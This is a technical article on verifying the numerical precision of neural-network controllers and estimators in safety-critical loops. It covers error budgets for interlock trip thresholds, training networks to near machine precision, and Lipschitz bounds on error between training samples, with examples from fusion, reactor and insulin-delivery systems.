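# Verifying the Numerical Precision of Learned Controllers in Safety-Critical Loops

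## What precision means for a learned function in a safety loop

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements of a physical process and sets the process's inputs to hold it near a desired state. A thermostat, for example, reads a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it reads next. This cycle is a feedback loop, and engineers call the process being controlled (the room, a reactor, a patient's blood sugar) the plant. Traditionally, people wrote the controller's rule by hand or derived it from equations, but engineers increasingly fit it to data, usually as a neural network. Where a wrong output could melt a component or hurt a person, they need to know how accurate the fitted rule is and whether anyone can check.

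*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, describes the loop with three equations. The plant's next state is x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), t), where x is the state and u is the command. The sensors return y(t) = h(x(t), t), which may differ from the state itself. The controller computes the command u(t) = κ(r(t), y(t), t), where r is the state the operators want. A network can stand in for f, as a model of the plant, or for κ, as the controller. It can also infer some quantity from the sensor signals without commanding anything.

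The same review separates functional requirements, which describe the job (the temperature should settle around 30 °C), from safety requirements, which describe what must not happen (the temperature must never go above 60 °C). Many plants leave the safety requirement to a separate safety interlock, which forces the system into a safe state or blocks an action when a monitored value crosses a threshold. An early patent, *Safe system provided with neural circuit*, describes a system of this sort that is separate from the ordinary process control, detects when the process has exceeded a safety limit, and returns the process to a safe state without waiting for an operator.

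WEST, a French tokamak (a ring-shaped fusion machine that confines hot plasma with magnets), has both layers. In *WEST advanced wall protection achievements toward long pulse operation*, Mitteau, Aumeunier and colleagues (2026) describe a band of temperatures below each wall component's limit. The control system reduces the heating power when a component's temperature is in this band. If the temperature exceeds the limit, a hard-wired connection ends the plasma, whatever the control software is doing.

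### Networks that command and networks that estimate

A learned function approximator is a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters are fitted to samples of another function. The network itself is ordinary arithmetic, made up of layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. In *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, a thesis for the certification company Lloyd's Register, Paven (1996) pointed out that a conventional program implements an algorithm, whereas a network is a model built from data, with no rigorous specification of what it should do.

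In AIDANET, an insulin-delivery system for people with type 1 diabetes, a neural network issues dosing commands. It replaces a model predictive controller, an algorithm that predicts the effects of possible doses at each step and picks the best one. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Pryor and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the network on six adults for one week each. A systematic review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, reports that the network needs 11 Kb of storage, against roughly 3,500 Kb for the previous version. The review also reports a retrospective comparison in which 99% of the network's commands for very small doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's. The two did not differ when blood glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where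 surplus insulin is most dangerous.

The network at EXL-50U, a Chinese tokamak, only estimates the probability of a coming disruption, in which the plasma suddenly loses confinement and subjects the surrounding structure to its heat and electromagnetic force. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network reads eight diagnostic signals and updates its estimate every millisecond. If the estimate exceeds a preset threshold, the central control system triggers a valve that fires a large quantity of gas into the plasma, so that the energy radiates away before it can concentrate on the wall. Some other estimators infer the fuel in an aircraft's tanks, as discussed in the section on proofs. *Safe Stopping Distances and Times in Industrial Robotics* proposes a network that predicts how far a robot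 arm will travel before it halts, as one channel of a redundant safety control.

If a commanding network gives slightly too much insulin, the next glucose reading shows the effect and the loop has a chance to correct it. An estimating network's output is compared with a threshold, so its error matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side. When the true value is just over the threshold, even a tiny underestimate can stop the interlock from acting.

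### Precise compared with what?

A claim that a network is accurate to four decimal places has meaning only relative to a reference function, the function the network is supposed to match. The reference can be a formula, a look-up table, a simulator, an optimal control law, or the physical quantity itself. How thoroughly the claim can be checked depends mostly on which of these it is.

Precision is easiest to check when anyone can compute the reference at any input. For AIDANET, an engineer can feed the same glucose history to the network and the original algorithm and subtract the outputs. The same is possible for a network that imitates a predictive controller for CERN's cooling towers, discussed further in the section on control loops. Such a comparison measures how closely the functions agree, not the clinical result. The protocol *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023) compares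 a related network with the controller it copies. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* reports that in that trial, patients' blood sugar stayed in the target range for almost the same amount of time under both. But two controllers can reach the same average outcome while giving different doses at particular moments.

Being able to compute the reference at any input does not mean that the network has been checked against it at every input. The exception is a reference with finitely many inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes networks that reproduce the look-up tables of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Across the 40 tables of the horizontal system, the networks cover 99.65% of entries on average, and a small conventional table supplies the rest. The system accepts only the discrete inputs on an enumerated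 list, so a tester can check every one. This is not possible with continuous inputs such as temperatures and flows.

Reference values can also take too long to compute. *Temperature Field Reconstruction of Tungsten Monoblock Divertor on EAST* (2026) proposes a network for the temperatures inside the divertor, the part of a tokamak that takes the exhaust heat, because the standard finite-element calculation is too slow to run live. That calculation can still check the network offline, but the longer each reference value takes, the closer people come to having only the samples they have already computed. The Korean tokamak KSTAR ran a surrogate, a fast stand-in for a slower model, inside its real-time control system to supply divertor heat flux and temperature; *Detachment control in KSTAR with Tungsten divertor* (2025) calls this a preliminary test. To learn a surrogate's error at a new input,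 somebody has to run the slower model there. If the data come from an experiment that nobody will repeat, there is no way to get a reference value at a new input. Any statement about the inputs between the samples then needs an extra assumption about how quickly the function and the network can change.

Physical reality is the hardest reference to check against, because it can be observed only through other instruments. Wu and Conti (2026), in *Application of Feedforward Neural Networks for Virtual Sensor Implementation in Nuclear Reactors*, trained networks to stand in for sensors at IEA-R1, a research reactor in São Paulo. Each network estimates one reading from several others. They trained on one fault-free operating cycle and tested on five more. For a temperature labelled T4, the mean error was similar in validation (0.33–0.54%) and in the test cycles (0.27–0.63%), though start-ups,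 shutdowns and power changes made every network less accurate. For N6, a signal that follows the reactor's power, the validation error was just under 0.5%, but the test error ranged from 30% to 200%. Part of that error came from dividing by very small readings while the reactor was off. The rest arose because the scale of the N6 sensor had changed between the first and second test cycles. The network's estimates still matched the old scale, and greater precision on the training cycle could not have revealed the problem.

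### Worst-case error, average error and machine precision

Let g be the reference function and N the network in exact arithmetic. The approximation error at an input x is N(x) − g(x). There are two common ways to summarize this error as a single number over the operating domain, the set of inputs for which the network is approved.

The worst-case error is the largest value of |N(x) − g(x)| anywhere in the domain, or more precisely the supremum, since the error may approach a bound without reaching it. The root mean square error, a kind of average, is the square root of the mean squared error over some collection of inputs.

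An interlock needs a bound on the worst-case error. Suppose a temperature network is exactly right on 9,999 inputs out of 10,000 and wrong by 100 °C on the remaining one. Its root-mean-square error is √(100² / 10,000) = 1 °C. A reader who sees only "1 °C" on a data sheet would hardly guess that the network can be off by 100 °C, and if that error occurs where the plant overheats, the interlock could fail to trip. AIDANET's figure is a 99th percentile, not a root-mean-square or worst-case error, so the other 1% of commands could in principle be off by much more than 31.7 thousandths of a unit.

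Percentage error can mislead when the true value approaches zero. One of Wu and Conti's networks estimates the position of a safety rod, and its error was below 1% over most of the training cycle. Its mean percentage error in validation was still between 30% and 127%, because the rod's position goes to zero when the rod is fully lowered, which makes the percentage very large. They sensibly ignored the score and picked the network that followed the rod's movements best. If a threshold is in degrees, the error bound should be in degrees too.

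Machine precision is a property of computer arithmetic, not of learning. Computers store most real numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and machine precision is the relative spacing of these numbers near 1, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in single precision and 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double. Near 600, the gap between neighbouring numbers is about 0.00006 in single precision and 10⁻¹³ in double. Fitting a network "to machine precision" means reducing its approximation error to roughly this scale. Rounding error is the difference between the network's output in exact arithmetic and its output on real hardware, where every multiplication and addition may round its result. A network can have a small approximation error and a large rounding error, or the reverse.

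### The error budget of a trip

The later sections use a running example. In an imaginary plant, one component must stay below 600 °C, but its temperature cannot be measured directly. A network estimates that temperature from several other measurements, which the software has normalised (rescaled to a common range such as −1 to 1). An interlock shuts the plant down when the estimate reaches a trip threshold, and the problem is to decide how high that threshold may be.

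Let T be the true temperature, x the true inputs and z the inputs as the sensors report them. As before, g is the reference function, here a physical model of the component, and N is the network in exact arithmetic. Let R be the network as the hardware runs it. The interlock sees R(z), and the gap between that number and the truth splits into four pieces:

T − R(z) = [T − g(x)] + [g(x) − g(z)] + [g(z) − N(z)] + [N(z) − R(z)]

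Nothing has happened yet except adding and subtracting the same quantities. But each bracket now has its own cause and its own specialist.

| Error | What it compares | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-model error | the real temperature and the physical model | 3 °C |
| Sensor error | the model at the true inputs and at the measured ones | 2 °C |
| Approximation error | the model and the network | 4 °C |
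| Rounding error | the network in exact arithmetic and on hardware | 0.01 °C |

By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most the sum of the individual error bounds, so |T − R(z)| ≤ 3 + 2 + 4 + 0.01 = 9.01 °C. When the component is at 600 °C, the interlock may receive a value as low as 590.99 °C, so its threshold can be no higher than that.

The sensor bound is in degrees at the output, so it already accounts for how steeply the model responds to its inputs. Where the model is steep, a small input error can become a large temperature error. The approximation bound has to hold at the measured inputs z, so z must also lie in the operating domain. If a sensor fault pushes z outside that domain, the 4 °C and 2 °C bounds are both no longer guaranteed.

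The sum is too pessimistic for random, independent errors, since all four will seldom reach their maximum with the same sign at the same moment. This reasoning doesn't suit the approximation error, which is a fixed function of the input. If the network reads 4 °C low at some operating point, it will read 4 °C low there every time, and a plant may stay at that point for hours. The section on certification standards covers the official rules for combining errors when setting thresholds.

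### What a wrong bound costs

Suppose the 4 °C bound came from tests that missed a narrow region where the network reads 12 °C low. The threshold is still 590.99 °C, so in that region the component reaches 602.99 °C before the interlock acts, even with perfect sensors, a perfect model and no rounding. With the other errors at their limits, it reaches 608 °C. This is a missed trip, and no alarm would reveal the faulty bound because the interlock is working as configured.

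If the true worst case is 4 °C but the best provable bound is 40 °C, the threshold drops to 554.99 °C. A plant that normally runs at 560 °C could then no longer run at all, although the network is adequate. Even a tight bound reduces the operating range, because the estimate can err upwards as well as down. With a 4 °C bound the threshold is 590.99 °C, and a true temperature of 581.98 °C may already cause a shutdown. Operators have to stay below that temperature to avoid needless trips. In general, they lose a margin of twice the total bound, here about 18 °C.

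In power-grid protection, "security" concerns false trips and "dependability" concerns missed ones (*Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, 2026). Zhou and colleagues' disruption predictor made both kinds of error in 160 test discharges on EXL-50U. It caught 42 of 51 disruptions at least 15 milliseconds ahead, missed 9, and raised false alarms in 18 of the 109 discharges that did not disrupt. A different threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. These counts do not bound the network's error in physical units, because nobody can compute the "true" probability of a disruption to compare with its output.

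A needless trip can also do harm. Mitteau and colleagues report that at WEST, a stray reflection or a hot chip of material can raise a false alarm, and the automatic cut in heating power may then set off plasma instabilities that shorten the discharge. For a network that detects electrical arcs on a heating antenna and cuts its power, they chose a threshold by weighting false alarms more heavily than missed arcs. The network still flagged all 11 arcs in the validation films, but 11 is too few to infer much about how reliably it would detect others.

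### What machine precision would buy

If somebody trained the network until its approximation error fell from 4 °C to the spacing of double-precision numbers, and proved that this held over the whole operating domain, the total error would fall from 9.01 °C to 5.01 °C and the threshold would rise to 594.99 °C. The 4 °C gain may well be worth having, but reducing the approximation error to 0.1 °C would achieve 3.9 °C of that. The remaining twelve orders of magnitude would add only 0.1 °C. The model would still be wrong by up to 3 °C and the sensors by up to 2 °C, and the hardware would round as before.

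The 3 °C figure also overstates the accuracy of the physical model. WEST's infrared cameras measure radiation, and converting this to temperature requires assuming an emissivity, the fraction of an ideal body's radiation that the surface emits. Mitteau and colleagues give the example of a tungsten block with an apparent temperature of 454 °C. Its actual temperature is 508 °C if its emissivity is 0.7, 567 °C at 0.5, 675 °C at 0.3, and 1,026 °C at 0.1, which is very low but within the range observed on WEST's tungsten. For machine protection, WEST assumes a constant emissivity for each component and adjusts it regularly, typically once a year. If the assumed emissivity were 0.7 but the block's were 0.1, a network that reproduced the conversion to sixteen digits would still return 508 °C for a block at 1,026 °C.

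## How networks are fitted to near machine precision, and what happened off the training samples

Training a network means adjusting its parameters to make a number called the loss small. When the network has to match samples of a reference function, the loss is usually the mean squared difference between its outputs and the sample values. A loss near zero therefore shows that the network closely matches the reference function at the sampled inputs, but an interlock will mostly act on other inputs. Several of the experiments below produced networks that were nearly perfect on the training points and badly wrong elsewhere.

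### Why ordinary training stalls

In theory, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy, but Wang and Lai (2023), in *Multi-stage Neural Networks*, report that errors rarely fall below about 10⁻⁵ in practice, however large the network and however long the training. They demonstrated this on an easy target, sin(2x + 1) + 0.2e^(1.3x), on the interval from −1 to 1, by fitting a network with three hidden layers of 20 units each to 300 evenly spaced samples. The loss fell quickly for about 5,000 steps and then levelled off near 10⁻⁷, which left an error of around 10⁻⁴. Adding layers, units or samples made no real difference. A second optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) reached the same plateau sooner but did not get past it.

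An error of this size would already be small enough for the trip example. If the software scales temperatures from 0 to 1,000 °C onto the range −1 to 1, one unit is 500 °C, and 10⁻⁴ of a unit is 0.05 °C. The error budget allows 3 °C for the physical model alone.

The error that remains at the plateau is a fast ripple around the correct curve. It comes from spectral bias, the tendency of training to fit a function's slow variations first and its fast ones much later or never. The starting weights are part of the cause. Each unit in the first hidden layer computes tanh(wx + b), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped step and the weight w sets its steepness. Networks usually start with small random weights, which keep signals from growing or vanishing as they pass through the layers, so an untrained network varies slowly. But a wave of amplitude 1 and frequency f (in cycles per unit of x) has slopes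 of up to 2πf. To fit it, training has to increase the weights to about that size, which takes many small steps.

Ng, Wang and Lai (2024) give a more general account in *Spectrum-Informed Multistage Neural Network*. For an infinitely wide network trained in tiny steps, the error splits into independent components, and each shrinks exponentially at its own rate. In an ordinary network, these rates fall steeply as frequency increases. If a ripple's rate is a thousand times lower than the main curve's, removing the ripple takes a thousand times as long.

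Wang and Lai show the effect with the function (1 − x²/2) cos[m(x + 0.5x³)], which oscillates faster as m grows. From 300 samples, an ordinary network fitted the function well at m = 3, missed parts of it at m = 15, and failed completely at m = 30.

### Fitting in stages

Wang and Lai's remedy is to leave the first network as it is and train a second one on whatever the first got wrong. In the notation used earlier, g is the reference function and N the finished network. The method goes like this:

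1. Normalise the inputs and outputs, and fit an ordinary network N₀ to the samples.
2. At every sample, compute the residual e₁(x) = g(x) − N₀(x), which is the approximation error with its sign reversed.
3. Divide the residual by its root mean square, ε₁, so that its typical size is 1. Networks with standard starting weights fit data badly when the values are much larger or smaller than 1.
4. Find the residual's dominant frequency f, the frequency of the strongest wave in it. Build a new network N₁ with its first-layer weights multiplied by a scale factor large enough for that frequency. Use a sine in its first layer instead of tanh, because a sine keeps turning and tanh only rises.
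5. Train N₁ on the normalised residual and add the two networks: N₀(x) + ε₁N₁(x).
6. Compute the residual of the sum, and repeat from step 3 until it is small enough.

After four stages the result is N(x) = N₀(x) + ε₁N₁(x) + ε₂N₂(x) + ε₃N₃(x). No single network has to be especially accurate. Suppose ε₁ is 10⁻⁴ and N₁ fits the normalised residual to within 10⁻³. Multiplying N₁ by ε₁ also multiplies its error by ε₁, so N₀(x) + ε₁N₁(x) is off by only about 10⁻⁷.

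Two networks with about 2,400 weights between them reached an error of 10⁻⁷, the limit of single precision, while one network with about 2,700 weights plateaued at a higher error. Wang and Lai then switched to double precision and added a third and a fourth network, which brought the error close to 10⁻¹⁶. They found that the error after k training steps follows exp(−√k/25), so reaching 10⁻¹⁰ takes about 330,000 steps. With a single network, the error fell only as 1/k, so the same accuracy would take ten billion steps, even if the optimiser never got stuck.

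The setting was about as favourable as possible, with one input, a smooth formula as the reference and noise-free data. The 10⁻¹⁶ error was also measured against the data, and Wang and Lai describe no separate test points for it. They present the method as a proof of concept and name two open problems. Convergence slows as the number of inputs grows, and where the target is steep, the residual develops local peaks that later stages can't remove.

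Ng and colleagues confirmed the problem with more inputs. On a smooth function of two variables, three stages of the original method reduced the error only to 10⁻⁸. They replaced the single scale factor with a Fourier transform of the residual, which breaks it down into waves, and gave the first layer the frequencies and phases of the strongest waves. Three stages then reduced the error to 10⁻¹³. They also fitted a snapshot of a simulated turbulent flow on a 512 × 512 grid to an error of about 10⁻¹⁶ in four stages.

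They note that if the first layer has half as many units as there are grid points, it can hold the complete Fourier transform of the data, and so it matches every grid value before any training. An exact match on a grid is therefore not impressive in itself. Classical interpolation formulas also provide one, and their accuracy between grid points also depends on how smooth the function is.

### How many samples a stage needs

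The scale factor in step 4 can be too small or too large. Wang and Lai tested a range of values on the m = 30 function, again with 300 samples. They report the factor corrected for the size of the starting weights. The best fits came from values between about 17, which is π times the function's dominant frequency of 5.5, and 50, which is a sixth of the number of samples. A factor of 35 worked well. From 60 upwards the networks began to overfit, matching the samples at the expense of the underlying function.

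In the extreme case, Wang and Lai set the scale factor to 300, equal to the number of samples. The training loss was tiny, but the validation error, measured at inputs kept out of training, was extremely large. The training loss also fell unusually fast in the overfitted runs, so an engineer who ranked the runs by training loss could easily have picked a bad one. A large scale factor lets the network change steeply enough to follow a fast residual, but it also lets the network take almost any value between samples.

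Together, the two limits require n, the number of samples, to be greater than 6πf, because the factor must be above πf and below n/6. The interval from −1 to 1 holds 2f waves, so each wave needs more than 3π samples, or about ten. After three stages, Wang and Lai's residual had a dominant frequency of 150, so the fourth stage needed about 2,830 samples, far more than the 300 that were plenty for the first network.

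A more precise fit needs more training samples, because the residual oscillates faster as it shrinks. Wang and Lai found, for different target functions and network sizes, that the residual's frequency rises as ε^(−1/6), where ε is its root mean square. Cutting the error by a factor of a million therefore multiplies the frequency by ten. For a function of one variable, going from an error of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁶ takes about a hundred times as many samples.

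This rule of thumb comes from experiments, and it can fail because an engineer has to read f off the residual at the samples, where waves that are too fast for the samples don't show up. 301 evenly spaced samples between −1 and 1 are 1/150 apart. The wave sin(300πx) has a frequency of 150 and is exactly zero at every one of them. Adding a thousand times this wave to a finished network would not change the training loss. To rule out such an error, an engineer has to know something about both the function and the network besides the samples, such as a limit on how steeply each can change, which the next section covers.

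### Physics-informed networks with a low loss and a wrong answer

Engineers can also train a network without any samples of the solution, if they know the equation it obeys. A physics-informed neural network approximates the solution of a differential equation, such as the one for heat flow in a wall. The training program inserts the network into the equation and computes the difference between the two sides, called the equation residual. It then minimises the squared residual at chosen training points, along with the network's mismatch with the boundary and initial conditions.

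These networks sometimes fail on simple equations, returning a wrong solution with a low loss. To find out why, Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, plotted the residual between the training points. One case was the convection equation, which describes a wave moving at constant speed. The exact solution was sin(x − 50t), but a network trained on a grid of 400 interior points returned zero over most of the domain. Zero satisfies the equation but doesn't match the starting wave. The network's output therefore has to change from the wave to zero somewhere, and the residual should be large there. It was large, except at the training points, where it dipped.

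Andersen and Matsubara also computed the loss on 10,000 random points not used in training. The training loss fell while this test loss stayed high. They write that they had not seen a direct comparison of the two in the earlier literature on these networks, although the field had studied the failures for several years. The test is easy to run because evaluating the residual at a new point requires only the equation, not the true solution. But a small residual at nearly every point doesn't guarantee a small error. For example, a network that returns zero has no residual over most of the domain and is still completely wrong there.

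Researchers had previously attributed such failures to the optimiser getting trapped or to single-precision arithmetic being too coarse. Andersen and Matsubara tested the arithmetic explanation on the wave equation, which Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, had solved in double precision with a 101 × 101 grid (10,201 points). When Andersen and Matsubara kept double precision but cut the grid to 12 × 12 (144 points), the network failed, and the residual dipped sharply at exactly those points. When they added regularisation, an extra term in the loss that discourages overfitting, the network succeeded on the same 144 points.

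The extra term penalises the slope of the residual at each training point, to keep the residual from being zero at the point and rising sharply beside it. In theory this doubles the computation per training step, but training needs far fewer points. Counting boundary points, the regularised network used 444 points and had a root-mean-square error of 0.038% of the solution's size. The unregularised double-precision network on the dense grid used 10,504 points and had an error of 0.81%. Penalising large weights, a more common kind of regularisation, also fixed the failure on the convection equation, but more slowly.

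Some failures come from a stuck optimiser rather than overfitting. On the Allen–Cahn equation, whose solution has sharp fronts, the training and test losses both stayed high in single precision. Switching to double precision got the optimiser unstuck, although the test loss began to rise again late in training. An engineer can tell which problem is present by comparing the two losses. If the training loss is low but the test loss is high, higher precision won't help, because the optimiser has already minimised the training loss.

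### High-precision training in 2026

Webb, Jerad and Cartis (2026), in *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, reach close to machine precision with a single network and a better optimiser. They attribute the usual plateau to ill-conditioning, meaning that some changes to the parameters alter the loss greatly and others hardly at all. A simple optimiser must take steps short enough for the steep directions, so it makes slow progress along the flat ones.

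The optimiser builds on the Gauss–Newton method. At each step it treats every residual as a linear function of the parameters and solves the resulting least-squares problem, which in effect rescales the steep and flat directions. The linear approximation is accurate only near the current parameters, so a damping term limits the length of the step. The full least-squares problem is too big to solve repeatedly, so the program randomly compresses it into a much smaller one. The first phase of training looks for a region where the method needs very little damping, even if the loss falls slowly, and the second descends to the minimum from there.

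Webb and colleagues report a relative error of 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for Poisson's equation in five dimensions and 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the wave equation. For Burgers' equation, a standard test with a steep internal front, the error fell to 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ in under six minutes on one graphics processor. The error for flow in a closed cavity was much larger, at 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Each figure is an average, the root mean square of the error divided by that of the solution. The errors were measured at points not used in training, so they are better evidence of accuracy than a training loss.

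Two months after Andersen and Matsubara attributed the failures to overfitting, Webb and colleagues wrote that for such networks "overfitting is not a genuine concern". The different set-ups largely explain the disagreement. Andersen and Matsubara's network has about 50,000 parameters, and in the failed wave-equation run it had to satisfy conditions at only 444 points. For the same equation, Webb and colleagues used a network of 11,225 parameters and 32,768 points in the interior alone, so the network had little capacity to fit the training points and behave differently between them. Their claim is reasonable for training this dense, but the 144-point experiment contradicts it as a general statement about physics-informed networks.

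A root-mean-square error this small also limits the worst error at the tested points, but it proves nothing about untested inputs. If M test points have a root-mean-square error of r, none of them can have an error above r√M. The same bound allowed a 100 °C error at one of 10,000 inputs when the root-mean-square error was 1 °C. With a million test points, a root-mean-square error of 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ means that the error at any of them is at most 3 × 10⁻¹³, which is too small to affect any interlock.

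With ordinary training, the error still levels off at about the same point as it used to. In *Comparison of neural and spline representations for physics-informed learning*, Duvigneau (2026) trained networks of 20 different shapes on several equations, using two standard optimisers in turn, and found a plateau near 10⁻⁴. Unusually, he reports the largest error as well as the average, both measured on a separate grid of 512 × 512 points. For Poisson's equation in two dimensions, his largest network had an average error of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ and a largest error of 6.8 × 10⁻⁴, about ten times the average. He mapped the errors of one network and found them concentrated at the edges of the domain. Errors there would be a problem in a plant whose trip threshold lies near the top of the training range.

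| Result | Error | Measured on | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lai, four networks, one input | about 10⁻¹⁶ | training data | average |
| Webb and colleagues, Poisson, five inputs | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ (relative) | separate points | average |
| Webb and colleagues, Burgers | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ (relative) | separate points | average |
| Duvigneau, Poisson, two inputs | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | separate points | average |
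| Duvigneau, same networks | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ | separate points | largest on the grid |

The last row is the largest error found at 262,144 points. The true maximum may lie between those points, so even this row does not give the worst-case error an interlock requires.

Duvigneau trained each network five times from different random starts. One small network had an average error of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ in its best run and 0.31 in its worst, about a thousand times larger. An accuracy figure applies only to one set of trained weights, so an engineer who retrains the network has to measure it again.

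He also solved the same equations with splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly. On the two-dimensional Poisson problem, a spline with 4,761 parameters had an average error of 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ and a maximum error of 9.0 × 10⁻⁹. Mathematicians have also proved how fast the worst-case error of the best spline fit to a smooth function shrinks as the pieces get smaller. If the reference function is smooth and has only two or three inputs, a safety engineer seems to have little reason to choose a network over a spline.

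### What an exact fit means when the data are noisy

Wang and Lai, and Ng and colleagues, assume perfect data, and the physics-informed networks use no measurements, but readings from a plant contain noise. Suppose the engineers in the trip example put a temporary thermocouple on the component in a test rig and train the network on its readings. Each reading is yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is the noise. If the network matches every reading exactly, then N(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and its approximation error at that sample is N(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ) = ηᵢ. With noise of up to 2 °C, a network with a training error of 10⁻¹⁶ can still be wrong by 2 °C at the training inputs.

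A looser fit to noisy readings can be closer to the truth because it averages out the noise. Linear regression is the textbook case. If engineers fit a model of the right form, with p coefficients, to n readings that have independent noise of standard deviation σ, the expected mean squared error against the true values at the sampled inputs is σ²p/n. With σ = 1 °C and 1,000 readings, fitting 10 coefficients gives a root-mean-square error of 0.1 °C. Fitting 1,000 coefficients makes the curve pass through every reading, so the training error is zero, but the root-mean-square error against the true values is 1 °C.

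Multi-stage training would run into this problem at its second stage. On the scale used above, noise of 1 °C is 2 × 10⁻³ of a unit, twenty times the level at which an ordinary network stalls. The first residual would therefore be nearly all noise. Step 3 would enlarge the noise to size 1, and step 4 would build a network steep enough to follow it. Because the noise at one sample is independent of the noise at the next, that network would have to swing back and forth between samples. Ng and colleagues note in passing that noise may cause models with very low training loss to overfit. Spectral bias helps somewhat here, because ordinary training fits the smooth curve first and an engineer can stop it before it fits the noise.

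With noisy data, a training error far below the noise level is a warning sign. Sometimes such a low error is impossible. If two readings at the same input differ by 1 °C, no function can match both, and the best any network can do is pass halfway between them.

Simulated data have no random noise, but a finite-element program divides the component into small cells, which introduces a fixed error into the temperatures it computes. A network that fits these data exactly reproduces that error, which counts towards the reference-model bound.

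## How much error can remain between training samples

To bound the error between training samples, an engineer needs to know how far an input can be from the nearest sample and how much the network and the reference function can change over that distance.

A function's Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much its output can change per unit change of input. If the reference function g has Lipschitz constant L_g, then |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L_g‖x − x′‖ for any two inputs x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between them. The network N has Lipschitz constant L_N. The fill distance h is the greatest distance from any point of the operating domain to its nearest sample.

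Let x be any input and xᵢ the sample nearest to it. The error at x splits into three parts:

N(x) − g(x) = [N(x) − N(xᵢ)] + [N(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)] + [g(xᵢ) − g(x)]

The first bracket is at most L_N h and the third at most L_g h, because x and xᵢ are no more than h apart. The second is the error at the sample. Therefore

|N(x) − g(x)| ≤ |N(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| + (L_N + L_g)h

Fitting the samples more closely reduces only the first term.

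### The bound in the trip example

Suppose the temperature network has two inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and neither the network nor the physical model changes by more than 400 °C per unit. The engineers compute the model on a 100 × 100 grid that includes the edges, so neighbouring samples are 1/99 apart. The centres of the grid cells are the inputs farthest from any sample, at a distance of (√2/2)/99 ≈ 0.00714. The second term of the bound is therefore 800 × 0.00714 ≈ 5.7 °C, which exceeds the 4 °C in the error budget.

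An ordinary network might be off by 0.05 °C at the samples, which gives a total of 5.76 °C. If multi-stage training reduces that error to 10⁻¹³ °C, or even to zero, the total is still 5.71 °C.

To guarantee 4 °C, the engineers need a fill distance of 0.005, which takes 143 points per axis, or 20,449 in all. With six inputs, the distance from the centre of a cell to its corners grows to √6/2 times the spacing, so they need 246 points per axis, or 246⁶ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁴ in all. A model that returns one value per millisecond would take about 7,000 years to compute them. If the six sensors mostly rise and fall together, the engineers need fewer points, because the samples have to cover only the combinations of readings that can occur.

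Many reference models are much slower than that. *Deep learning observables in computational fluid dynamics* (Lye, Mishra and Ray, 2019) reports that one simulation of the air flow around a two-dimensional wing section took about seven hours on a computing cluster, so the method was designed for training sets of around 100 runs. In the trip example, 100 samples on a 10 × 10 grid would guarantee only an error of at most 63 °C. At seven hours each, the 20,449 samples needed to guarantee 4 °C would take 16 years to run one after another.

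The bound is conservative because it covers the case where N falls at 400 °C per unit and g rises at that rate in the same place. A trained network usually follows the reference function more closely, and the section on proofs describes how comparing gradients can show this. Without such a comparison, a look-up table has a tighter error guarantee than the network. A table that returns the value at the nearest sample is off by at most L_g h, which is 2.9 °C on the 100 × 100 grid.

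Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, derive the best possible reconstruction from samples and a Lipschitz constant M. A sample with the value yᵢ at xᵢ confines g(x) to the range from yᵢ − M‖x − xᵢ‖ to yᵢ + M‖x − xᵢ‖. At each x, the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit enclose every function consistent with the data. The best estimate lies halfway between these two limits, and its worst-case error is half the largest gap between them. If all 10,000 samples in the trip example showed the same temperature, this error would again be 2.9 °C, so no training method could guarantee a smaller one from the same information. Petersen and Zech also show that a network can reproduce the halfway function exactly, with weights computed directly from the samples without training, provided that distance is measured as the sum of the absolute differences in each input.

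### Where the slope limits come from

The network's constant is easier to get, because anyone can inspect the weights. *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) derives a limit for ReLU networks. Their nonlinear function, max(0, t), never increases the distance between two values, so only the weighted sums can. Each layer's weights have a largest factor by which they can stretch a distance, and the product of these factors is an upper limit on L_N. If each of five layers can stretch distances by up to 4, the limit is 4⁵ = 1,024. The true constant is often much smaller, since the layers seldom all stretch in the same direction.

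The samples alone can't determine the reference function's constant. Petersen and Zech note that the steepest slope between any two samples is only a lower limit on it, because g may be steeper in between. If g had an extra cone-shaped bump 100 °C high, centred in one cell of the 100 × 100 grid and just narrow enough to miss the four corners, none of the 10,000 sample values would change, but the network would be wrong by 100 °C at the centre of that cell. With a million samples, a narrower bump would have the same effect. So if we know only g's sample values, its value anywhere else could be any number.

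A slope limit rules out such bumps. The cone's sides have a slope of 14,000 °C per unit. Under a limit of 400 °C per unit, a bump that misses the corners can be at most 2.9 °C high. More generally, DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020) state in *Neural Network Approximation* that without an assumption about the class of functions g belongs to, no bound on the error at new inputs can be proved.

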